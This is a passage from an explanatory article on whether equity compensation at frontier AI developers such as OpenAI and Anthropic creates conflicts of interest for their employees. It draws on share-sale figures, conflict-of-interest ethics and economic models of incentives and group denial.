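# Equity compensation at frontier AI developers as a conflict of interest for employees

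## What equity pay is and when it creates a conflict of interest

Equity compensation is pay in shares, or in rights to shares or profits, in place of cash. Technology companies have long used it to attract staff and give them a reason to want the company to do well. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), pay much of their staff this way, and the shares can become worth far more than the salaries.

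Equity pay at frontier AI developers matters to the public because of what these companies build. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity and warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Employees are better placed than almost anyone outside to know how safe the systems are, and governments, journalists and customers rely on what they say. A financial stake in the company's success could affect employees' judgment by changing what they sincerely believe about their employer. It could also affect their speech by changing what they are willing to say, whatever they believe. People tend to call both effects a "conflict of interest" without distinguishing them.

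### From job offer to sale

Suppose an engineer, Ruth, joins an AI company whose shares do not trade on any exchange. She receives a salary and options on 9,600 shares. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. Ruth's price is $3. If the shares rise to $26, each option is worth $23 to her. If they fall to $2, she lets the options lapse.

Ruth earns her options by staying at the company, on a schedule called vesting. They vest at 200 a month for four years. Her contract also has a cliff, a minimum period of work before any equity vests. Nothing vests for the first twelve months, and then 2,400 options vest at once, so if she resigns in month eleven she leaves with none. By month thirty she has 6,000 vested options and 3,600 unvested ones, which she would lose by leaving. At a share price of $26, resigning that month would cost her $82,800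 before tax.

Later the company adds restricted stock units (RSUs) to Ruth's pay. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually staying at the company for a set period. She pays nothing for it, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does, while an option is worth exercising only if the share price is above the exercise price. Private companies often also require that the company first go public or be sold.

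If Ruth had joined OpenAI before its restructuring, she would have received profit participation units (PPUs) instead, which were claims on the company's future profits. Under OpenAI's unusual structure, outside investors also bought a right to a subsidiary's profits rather than ordinary shares, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* explains. In May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI has since completed the change, after 18 months of negotiation, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*.

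Ruth's gains are still on paper. Her first chance to get cash is a tender offer, in which investors or a private company itself buy shares from existing holders. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to 20 percent of their holding, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On those terms, in month thirty, Ruth exercises her 6,000 options and sells 1,200 of the shares at $26 each, for a gain of $27,600.

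Two years later the rest of her options have vested, she has exercised them, and the company lists at $80 a share. She now holds 8,400 shares, not counting her RSUs, but they are subject to a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may sell only some of their shares or none at all. A lock-up usually lasts 180 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), though companies increasingly release shares in stages. If Ruth's company copies Anthropic's schedule, she may sell 10 percent on the first trading day (840 shares) and another 35 percent after the annual results (2,940 shares). She has to hold the other 4,620 for longer. They are worth $369,600 at the listing price, and a 10 percent fall from that price would reduce their value by about $37,000.

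Ruth is invented, but the prices in her example are close to real ones. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in mid-2026, and that its tender offer that April paid $25.91 a share. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the shares listed at $83.

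The value of the equity she holds therefore depends on how well the company does, and she has to keep her job to earn the rest.

### What a conflict of interest is

No ordinary English dictionary seems to have had an entry for "conflict of interest" before 1971, according to Davis and Johnston's *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (2009), and professions still use the term in different ways.

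In an influential 1993 account, the Harvard scholar Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favors to friends. Thompson (2009) writes in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that most of them are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and Thompson does not claim that it corrupts people more.

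The word "tends" matters because Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that raises the risk of a bad decision, whether or not anyone is actually swayed. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company and prescribes the right drug every time has a conflict of interest but has done nothing wrong. If the shares do sway her, she has committed a different and worse offense, which Thompson calls "the victory of the wrong interest".

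Thompson thinks that people accused of a conflict of interest do not answer the charge by saying they would never let money influence them. Outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision, an inquiry into motives would be intrusive, and decision makers do not always know their own motives. Others ask critics to ignore their finances and judge the decision itself, but most of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and the experts who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Asking to be judged on the decision alone looks especially weak for AI companies, where much of the evidence is internal.

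Other people depend on a professional's judgment, and Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, argues that a conflict of interest makes that judgment less reliable than it would otherwise be. In a commentary on the teaching case "Taking a Position of Influence", he considers an engineering professor whose university wants her on a grants committee while she is applying to it for money. She might mark rival proposals down without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that she marks them too generously. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis tells her. On his account, a conflict is a reason to trust a judgment less, though it may not show which way the judgment is skewed.

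### What an AI employee owes, and to whom

Both accounts need a primary interest, and it is not obvious what that is for someone like Ruth. A judge owes impartial judgment to the parties, and a doctor owes hers to the patient. An ordinary employee owes some loyalty to the firm. *The nature of conflicts of interest*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, lists shareholdings among the outside interests that can conflict with a public employee's duties at work, but Ruth's shares are in her own employer. Insofar as her duty is to the company, her shares give her a further reason to fulfil it, which is why the company pays her in shares.

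An employee with equity has a conflict of interest only if she also owes something to people outside the firm. Professional ethics may create such a duty. American engineering codes require engineers to put public safety first and also to act as faithful agents of their employers. But Davis and Johnston note that only about a fifth of American engineers hold a license, and AI research has no licensing body of its own.

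Corporate purpose may also create a duty that equity pay can conflict with. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The law assigns that balancing to the directors, so it does not by itself bind an engineer. But the company seems to expect something similar of its staff. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that it asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. The company would have little reason to ask this if every applicant put the mission ahead of the shares.

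An employee with no shares could still feel torn between duties to the firm and to the public. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* would class that as a conflict of obligation, because either duty could plausibly come first. Owning shares adds a personal financial reason to favor the firm.

The strongest basis for an outside duty is probably the job itself. Only some people at an AI company do work that is useful only if others can rely on their judgment.

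### A salesperson, an evaluator and a researcher

In Thompson's account, a conflict of interest is more severe when the gain is larger relative to normal income in the profession, when the person has more latitude, and when a bad judgment could do more harm. Independent review makes it less severe.

On Davis's account, a salesperson who owns shares in an AI developer barely has a conflict of interest when she sells a bank access to the company's model. Her shares give her a reason to praise the product, but so does her job, and the bank knows it. Nobody relies on her for an independent view of the model's safety. She must not lie to the bank, whether or not she owns shares. She would acquire a conflict if she agreed to give the bank impartial advice on which company's model to buy.

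A safety evaluator tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and her findings can delay it. She has discretion over how hard to probe, when to stop and how to interpret an ambiguous result. She also owns part of the company, which can lose customers if the release is delayed. This is a conflict of interest on any of the definitions, and it is more severe if nobody independent checks her work.

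The nearest parallel is in accounting. As Davis and Johnston describe the American rules, an auditor with a direct financial interest in a client is not independent, even after disclosing the interest. An accountant on a company's own staff cannot appear independent but must still be objective. The evaluator is in the staff accountant's position, but people who read a company's published safety results may mistake her for an independent auditor.

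The National Society of Professional Engineers has a rule that applies more closely to equity. It forbids members to accept a fee that depends on success where this may compromise their judgment. The concern is that a client's idea of success may be releasing a product by a certain date, while an engineer's should include the public's long-term interests. Shares resemble such a fee, but imperfectly, since one late release may hardly move the share price, while a disaster could make the shares worthless. The evaluator's stake therefore also gives her a reason to catch dangerous faults, though the strength of that reason depends partly on how soon she can sell.

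Suppose a researcher at the same company tells the public, in interviews and testimony, how large the risks of AI are. Thompson observes that conventional methods leave less room for improper influence. Nobody has a settled method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the researcher has enormous latitude and his audience cannot check him. They also cannot easily correct for his stake, because his shares could tempt him either to play down the danger so that regulators leave the company alone, or to talk up the technology's power because that makes it sound valuable, and he might overcorrect for either temptation.

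A conflict of interest doesn't mean that an employee should keep quiet. Architects and engineers must disclose their interests when they speak publicly on professional matters, and Davis and Johnston read the architects' rule as applying even to an architect who owns a single share in a company and writes in favor of its product. Thompson also accepts some conflicts for the sake of expertise, as when the discoverer of a treatment helps to design its trial. According to Harvard's Ash Center, he and Archon Fung warn against overbroad rules, citing an economist who was barred from working on student loan policy because she had student debt herself. A rule that disqualified everyone with AI equity would exclude many of the people who know the systems best.

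### Belief without silence, silence without belief

Thompson's and Davis's accounts cover only judgment, while the National Academies' definition covers "judgment or actions". Including actions matters here because a person can judge well and still say nothing.

Suppose the evaluator gets a borderline result. Without noticing, she gives the model the benefit of the doubt, concludes that it is safe, and says so to colleagues, reporters and her family. If her shares influenced how she read the result, they biased her judgment without making her afraid to say what she believes. Encouraging her to speak more openly would spread the mistake rather than correct it.

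Suppose instead that the researcher reads the same result correctly and thinks the release is reckless. But a third of his options have yet to vest and the next tender offer is in the spring, so he turns down an interview in which he would have said what he thinks. His equity has affected what he says but not his judgment.

The public hears no criticism in either case, so counting the employees who criticize their company in public cannot distinguish content employees from frightened ones. An anonymous survey might find the researcher, who would tell the truth if he had nothing to lose, but it would miss the evaluator, who would give the same answer in private as in public.

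The terms of the pay also affect judgment and speech differently. Any holding whose value rises and falls with the company's can bias judgment, including vested shares held by someone who left years ago. Pressure on speech depends more on what the company can still withhold, such as unvested equity, a place in the next tender offer or the job itself. OpenAI's exit agreements from 2019 to 2024 added vested equity to what the company could withhold. A former employee from whom the company can take nothing may still hesitate to criticize it if she thinks doing so would lower the price of shares she cannot yet sell.

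## How much employees hold and when they can sell

OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was until November 2026, so their employees have mostly depended on the company to arrange share sales and decide who can take part. Anthropic's listing also made its employees' total holdings public, while those of OpenAI's employees remain largely undisclosed.

### OpenAI's share sales

OpenAI had a tender offer pending at a valuation of $86 billion when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* (The Decoder) and Mint report the terms of three later sales.

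| Date | Total | Valuation | Buyer | Limits on sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | – | Outside investors | – |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | $30 million a person; shares held for at least two years |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | – |

More than 600 current and former employees sold OpenAI shares in October 2025. OpenAI had raised the cap from $10 million to $30 million per person at investors' request, and about 75 people sold the full amount. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the other sellers averaged at most $8.3 million each. Because of the two-year rule, this was the first chance for many of them to sell since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

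Sales figures don't show how much equity employees still hold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that he owns shares worth roughly $30 billion, about a thousand times the $30 million cap on sales.

OpenAI asked investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares in the earlier sales. In August 2026 it bought shares itself, according to two people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI declined to comment.

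A listing would let staff sell without waiting for another of these offers. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and expects it in 2027, but had set no date by early December. In a memo that week, Brockman told staff that going public would bring more scrutiny of business results and that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months. The company was running about 20 percent below its internal revenue target for the quarter. Employees waiting for the listing therefore have a large sum that depends on the next year's results.

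OpenAI's stock compensation totaled $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

### Anthropic's share sales and listing

Anthropic held a buyback in 2025 and a larger tender offer in April 2026, then listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. These details come from The Decoder, International Business Times UK, Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* and Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026).

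| Date | Total | Price or valuation | Buyer | Limits on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion valuation | Anthropic | 20 percent of a holding, up to $2 million; two years' service |
| April 2026 | About $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share, a $380 billion valuation | – | Open to selected shareholders |
| 19 November 2026 (listing) | $81.3 billion | $83 a share, a valuation of about $1.5 trillion | Public investors | 10 percent of a holding from the first day of trading |

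Employees who sold early missed large gains. The 2025 buyback used the price from that March's funding round, which Protos puts at $5.61 a share after adjusting for a later stock split. An employee who sold the maximum $2 million gave up about 356,000 shares, which would have been worth $29.6 million at the listing price. Those who sold in April 2026 received $4.66 billion for shares worth $14.9 billion seven months later. Staff who saw this may be slower to sell in future, which would keep more of their wealth tied to the company.

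Little of the $81.3 billion went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.65 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Mint. The company sold the rest. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, which accounts for all 23.65 million. So ordinary employees apparently sold nothing in the offering, and those who wanted cash had to sell on the open market afterward. Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold shares worth $280 million and kept about 239 million shares and RSUs, counting those in trusts, which means he sold about 1.4 percent of his stake.

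Before the listing, Anthropic tried to stop people from trading its shares without approval. In May 2026 it warned buyers and sellers that it did not allow special purpose vehicles (companies set up to pool investors' money for a single purchase) to buy its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) said that some of these vehicles got around such rules by signing side agreements with approved shareholders, and that the company was unlikely to do much enforcement. Shareholders could therefore sometimes raise cash without permission, though a cautious employee would have waited for the next official sale.

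Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion between them by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI's August purchase would bring the total to about $21 billion. At Anthropic, at least, employees still hold far more than they have sold.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

Holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The options' average exercise price was $2.91. Three months earlier, the gains were $98 billion, of which about half had vested.

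Those gains depend on the share price before the listing, which Protos calculates was about $71, based on a footnote in the prospectus. At $83, the 1.77 billion outstanding options are worth about $142 billion after the exercise price is subtracted. Employees also hold about 1.1 billion RSUs, worth roughly $90 billion. Mint (2026) gives the total as $232 billion and divides it by 5,300 employees, for an average of nearly $44 million each, not counting the founders.

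The average is only a rough guide. It leaves out shares that employees already own, and it divides by current staff although former employees may hold some of the options. It also counts equity that people have yet to earn. Most of the RSUs require both four years' service and a listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If Anthropic had listed at the end of June, it would have booked $2.9 billion of the RSUs' cost immediately and $23.7 billion in later years, which suggests that most of the required service still lay ahead. Across the options and RSUs together, probably about half of the $232 billion was unvested at the listing, perhaps more. Employees would lose this unvested equity if they left or were fired, so it is the part most likely to discourage them from criticising the company publicly.

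The value of this equity can change quickly. Nearly 2.9 billion options and RSUs are spread over 5,300 people, so a one-dollar move in the share price changes the average stake by about $540,000. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and were trading at $82 before the market opened on 24 November. Over those few days, the average employee lost about $16 million on paper.

### Why estimates of employee wealth differ

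Anthropic has disclosed how much equity its employees hold in total, but not how much each person holds. Estimates of how many employees are millionaires therefore come from outsiders' models.

Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees hold more than $1 million each. That would be 96 percent of the staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Sacra, a research firm, puts the number at roughly 2,800, even though its count includes former employees.

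The main reason for the gap is probably vesting. Sacra counts only vested equity, before tax. Hill appears to count unvested equity too, since so many staff are recent hires. Sacra also made its estimate before the listing, using a valuation of $1.35 trillion, while Hill used the higher valuation at the debut. Both firms have to guess how many people left, exercised their options or sold shares in earlier tenders.

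Sacra's estimate is closer to the number of employees who could resign now and still be millionaires, while Hill's is closer to the number who will be millionaires if they stay and the share price holds. Taken at face value, the difference suggests that at least 2,000 employees would have to stay to become millionaires. Unvested equity probably puts the most pressure on these employees.

It is unclear how reliable Sacra's and Hill's estimates are. Reuters, whose report Khaleej Times carried, could not verify Sacra's figure or an earlier Hill estimate that 598 employees would hold at least $100 million. Hill's later count of 5,100 comes from the same kind of model. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* that investors gave a lower figure than Hill's 598, at least 400 early employees with more than $100 million.

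Hill also estimates that about 2,800 Anthropic employees, slightly more than half the staff, each hold over $10 million. Sacra gives the same number for employees who are millionaires. In 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, managing calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity. Someone at the top of that range would take 53 years to earn $10 million in salary. Thompson's test of severity compares the possible gain with normal income in the profession. By that test, these holdings are very large even if Hill's estimate is several times too high.

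### Early and late hires

An employee's wealth depends heavily on when they joined. Anthropic options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for options granted in 2024. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million of stock once the options vest, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*.

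Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 has gained far less. After 30 June, the board approved RSUs it valued at about $64 each, according to Protos. A grant worth $1 million at that price would be worth $1.3 million at the listing price.

Most of the staff are closer to the second case. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four in five joined in that period. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that "being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior." A senior employee who also joined early can make a great deal. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024, which were worth about $1.1 billion before tax at the listing price.

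Early and late hires are also likely to face different pressures. Someone who joined in 2022 has probably earned most of her original grant, so she could resign and keep it. A recent hire has less money at stake but would lose most or all of it by leaving. If equity biases judgment, the effect should be largest among early hires, while the fear of losing unvested shares should weigh more on recent ones. Later grants make this difference less clear, because an early employee may have received new equity that has yet to vest.

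Benson also said that very few people were leaving Anthropic and that staff understood what they would give up by leaving. This is weak evidence that equity keeps them there. Employees might also stay because they like the work or believe in the company's mission, and Benson runs a business that trades private shares.

### When Anthropic's staff can sell

The 10 percent that staff other than the founders could sell on the first trading day was as many as 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the listing price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The article notes that outsiders cannot yet tell how many of those shares staff sold. On the same basis, the 35 percent that staff can sell after the annual results will be about 1.1 billion shares.

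Other releases come in between. The first, on 15 December, covers up to 303 million shares, but it is for small investors who hold less than 0.5 percent of the company, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The founders have to wait longer than their staff. They can sell up to 29 percent of their locked-up shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or after 180 days, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Most of the rest stays locked for up to a year.

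After the first two windows, most Anthropic employees will be able to sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, named after a rule of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan commits the employee in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Employees can set one up only during a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises some of them, told Business Insider that companies usually reserve such restrictions for senior staff and rarely impose them on a whole workforce.

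The policy aims to prevent insider trading and to let executives speak more freely to staff about sensitive matters. It also changes the financial incentives of employees who learn of a safety problem. Suppose the safety evaluator from the earlier example finds a serious fault in a model. She cannot rush to sell before the news gets out, so she has a financial reason to want the fault fixed. But if she has a sale scheduled for next month, she also has a reason to hope that nobody hears about it before then. Which reason is stronger depends on how much she has arranged to sell and how much she will have left.

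### Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AI staff at Google DeepMind and xAI hold shares in their parent companies, Alphabet and SpaceX, while AI staff at Meta hold shares in Meta itself. Alphabet and Meta have traded publicly for many years, so their employees can sell vested shares without a tender offer. Mint reports that large technology companies typically bar staff from trading during blackout periods and give them more freedom the rest of the time.

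These employees' wealth usually depends less on their own work. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a DeepMind evaluator who delays a model probably affects the value of her shares less than an Anthropic evaluator would. The DeepMind evaluator might even gain a little from Anthropic's success, because Alphabet was set to become its largest shareholder, according to NDTV Profit. Her shares could still be worth enough to make her reluctant to resign.

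SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, is a rough comparison. Its listing reportedly made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees (20 percent) millionaires on paper, whereas Hill estimates 96 percent at Anthropic. Most of SpaceX's staff work on rockets and satellites, so the figure is weak evidence about xAI's researchers. Many of SpaceX's new millionaires had also worked there for more than a decade, while some of Anthropic's had joined only a year or two before the listing.

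## What theory predicts about employees who own shares

Economists usually think of employee shares as a way to reduce conflicts of interest. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on an economist who shaped this field, describes his starting premise that people pursue their own differing interests and that the resulting conflicts cost organizations money. A company that pays its staff in shares hopes they will want what its shareholders want.

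Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analyzed a manager who also owns the company. While he owns all of it, every dollar he wastes is his own. Once he sells 5 percent, a dollar the company spends on a nicer office costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more on such things. As his share falls further, he also has less reason to put effort into finding profitable new projects, which Jensen and Meckling think is probably the bigger problem. They call these losses, together with what both sides spend on preventing them, agency costs, because they arise when one person (the agent) makes decisions on behalf of another (the principal). Paying the agent in shares should reduce agency costs, since he then bears part of any loss he causes.

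The argument is much weaker for ordinary employees, who own too little of a large company for their own work to affect their wealth much. *Employee Stock Options* (2025), a literature review, lists this free-rider problem among the skeptics' objections. An employee with $10 million of shares in a $1.5 trillion company owns 1/150,000 of it. If her work makes the company $1 million more valuable, her shares gain less than $7.

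Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, examined when options for ordinary staff would make sense as an incentive. At one company with more than 10,000 staff, a middle manager's options covered about 0.0001 percent of the firm. On their main assumptions, the grant was worthwhile as an incentive only if it led him to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost him about two cents. If two cents' worth of effort could produce that much, they argue, the company would have found a simpler way to get it. They conclude that companies give options to ordinary staff to attract people who are optimistic about the company and to keep them from leaving. Some other researchers think incentives play a part.

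They do allow that options could work as an incentive if an employee can greatly affect the company's value with little personal sacrifice, and the company can hardly tell whether she has done so. This fairly describes safety evaluators, whose managers may not know what another week of testing would have found. The standard argument against staff options as an incentive is therefore weakest for safety evaluators, the employees whose independence matters most.

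### What the share price leaves out

Even if shares aligned employees perfectly with shareholders, that would not align them with the public. A share price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new regulation. If releasing a model would do $10 billion of damage to other people and investors expect the company to pay for $2 billion of it, the share price leaves out the other $8 billion. An employee who judged the release by its effect on her shares would leave out that $8 billion too.

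For many ordinary harms the gap may be small, because a company worth $1.5 trillion has a lot to lose to courts and customers. The gap is largest for the worst disasters, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Jensen and Meckling point out, in discussing debt, that limited liability shifts the remaining risk to someone else rather than removing it. An entrepreneur who puts in $10,000 and borrows $100 million has a strong reason to try long shots, because he would keep most of the gains and his lenders would bear most of the losses. Lenders can anticipate this and refuse the loan or charge more for it. But most of the people whom an AI disaster would hurt have no contract with the company, so they have no chance to set terms.

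### What a pause or a protest would cost one employee

Suppose that Joan, an invented employee, holds $10 million of equity in an AI company. She has vested $4 million of it and would lose the other $6 million if she left. Before tax, she faces these costs:

| Event | Equity affected | Cost to Joan |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses development and its value falls by 20 percent | All $10 million | $2 million |
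| She criticizes the company and the share price falls by 0.01 percent | All $10 million | $1,000 |
| Her criticism creates a 5 percent chance of dismissal | $6 million unvested | $300,000 on average |
| The company threatens to take her vested equity | $4 million vested | Up to $4 million |

Joan's wealth depends heavily on company policy but very little on how her own words affect the share price. If her shares keep her quiet, it is mainly because the company could retaliate. Her expected loss from dismissal is 300 times her loss from the fall in the share price, which would have to reach 3 percent for the two to be equal. Most criticism won't lower the price that much, though an evaluator who revealed a serious hidden fault might.

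The 5 percent is an assumption, and the $6 million probably overstates her loss, because another AI company might hire her and grant her new shares. But unvested equity can discourage criticism even if the company only means it to keep staff from leaving. Oyer and Schaefer explain that options are especially good at keeping staff because they tend to gain value when the whole industry is booming and rivals are offering higher pay.

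The $2 million doesn't by itself give Joan a reason to misjudge a pause. She doesn't decide whether the company pauses, and changing her mind would hardly make a pause more or less likely. If she cared only about money, she would gain nothing by fooling herself. She has a reason to do so only if she has some influence over the decision, as an evaluator does, or if she cares about what she believes for its own sake, perhaps because she enjoys looking forward to being rich. Bénabou's model, discussed below, starts from the second possibility.

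### If the shareholders would die too

Joan would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so it may seem that no amount of stock could make her careless about that risk.

The trouble with this reply is that Joan would want to survive whether or not she owned shares. In his reading of Anthropic's prospectus on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes of the company's stock and bonds that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that outcome, and can learn little from the share price about how likely it is. Owning shares does give Joan a reason to want development to go faster.

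As a rough illustration, suppose Joan would pay $20,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, which implies a value of $20 million on avoiding certain death. A pause would remove the risk of catastrophe but cut the value of her shares by 20 percent. If her shares are worth $100,000, skipping the pause would benefit her on balance only if the risk were below about 0.1 percent. That limit rises to just under 1 percent if she holds $1 million in shares, and to 6.7 percent if she holds $10 million. It rises because her potential gain grows in proportion to her stake, while most of her potential loss is her life, whose value to her stays the same. Her neighbor, who owns no shares, faces the same risk of death without the potential gain.

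These figures surely err in assuming that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. She would probably pay more than $20,000 to avoid the risk once she was rich, and her second $5 million would improve her life less than her first. Economists measure how fast money loses its value to people with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. Oyer and Schaefer use 1 for fairly risk-tolerant employees and 2.5 for average ones. If Joan also has $500,000 in savings, a coefficient of 1 implies that losing a fifth of a $10 million stake hurts her about six times as much as losing a fifth of a $100,000 stake, rather than 100 times as much. With a coefficient of 2.5, the larger loss hurts only a tenth as much as the smaller one, because she would still be rich after it. At that level of risk aversion, the financial case against a pause is strongest for someone with a few hundred thousand dollars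 of shares and weakens as the stake grows beyond that.

So theory doesn't clearly predict that the richest employees will be the most biased, because it depends on what they want the money for. For someone who plans to give her shares away, the tenth million may do as much good as the first. Some of Anthropic's staff have such plans, and thezvi describes a class of shares that gives employees votes on special matters almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On this reasoning, a generous employee could have a stronger motive to favor fast development than a colleague who only wants a comfortable retirement.

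### Unvested shares and money in the bank

An extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, which also explains why a rich employee may speak more freely than a poorer one. Suppose Joan has $4.5 million in savings, including $4 million from selling her vested shares, and another $6 million in unvested shares. Her colleague Peter, who joined later, has $500,000 in savings and the same $6 million unvested. If the company fires them both, each loses $6 million, but Joan still has $4.5 million and Peter has only $500,000. The loss hurts Peter about three times as much as Joan with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, and more than thirty times as much with a coefficient of 2.5.

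Joan's unsold vested shares would protect her less than cash, since she may have to wait to sell them and their value could fall in the meantime. Selling them would also help her judgment a little, since a pause that cut the company's value by 20 percent would then cost her $1.2 million instead of $2 million. But she would still have $6 million that depends on the company's success, and she may well keep the beliefs she formed before she sold.

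If this is right, employees should be more willing to criticize their company soon after a share sale or a large vesting date than just before one. The effect would be weaker for anyone who has already committed the money, for instance by taking on a mortgage that only the next sale will cover.

### How denial spreads through a company

Joan still needs some motive to misjudge a policy that she can't change. The Princeton economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a model in which people want to feel hopeful about the future and can make themselves overlook bad news, at a price. It has four steps:

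1. A group works on a joint project. Each member's final payoff depends partly on his own work and partly on everyone else's.
2. All of them see the same news about the project, which is either good or bad.
3. Each member either accepts bad news or denies it, by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Someone who accepts it stops working on the project, while someone in denial carries on.
4. Before the results arrive, everyone spends some time looking forward to them or dreading them.

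Denial makes this wait more pleasant, but it leads people to waste effort on a bad project or even do harm. How tempting it is depends on what colleagues do. Sometimes carrying on after bad news still does some good, as when a sales team keeps trying in a mild recession. A colleague's blind optimism then improves the others' prospects and makes the truth easier for them to face. But when carrying on makes things worse, a colleague's denial harms those prospects, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

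Suppose that if everyone carries on, the project is worth 10 to each member when the news is good and −10 when it is bad. Stopping is worth 0. Before the news arrives, everyone thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being good. Half of each member's result depends on colleagues.

Now suppose a company where people normally accept bad news receives some. Joan's colleagues stop work, so she expects 0 if she accepts the news. Denying it would raise her expectation to 10, because someone who rarely deceives herself has no reason to doubt her own optimism.

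At a company where everyone habitually denies bad news, her colleagues carry on despite it. If she accepts the news, she expects −5 from the damage they will do to her. If she denies it, she expects only 8, because she knows about her own habit and can't be sure the news was good. Denial now improves her outlook by 13. It also harms her, through wasted effort and the effects of her own work, by the same amount at both companies. If that harm is between 10 and 13, she faces the facts at the first company and denies them at the second, so the same staff could settle into either habit and keep it.

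Both habits can sustain themselves only if (1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) is less than *d* × (−*L*). Here *q* is the initial chance of good news, *H* and *L* are the project's values after good and bad news, and *d* is the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 5. Denial can be contagious only in a group that started out optimistic. If people had initially put the chance of good news at 50 percent, the left side would be 10, and no degree of dependence on colleagues would be enough.

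Shares make the good outcome better for employees who hold them. If shares raise *H* from 10 to 15, denial improves Joan's outlook by 15 at the realistic company and by 17.5 at the other, so denial becomes more tempting at both. Shares can also increase *d*, because they tie each employee's wealth to everyone else's decisions.

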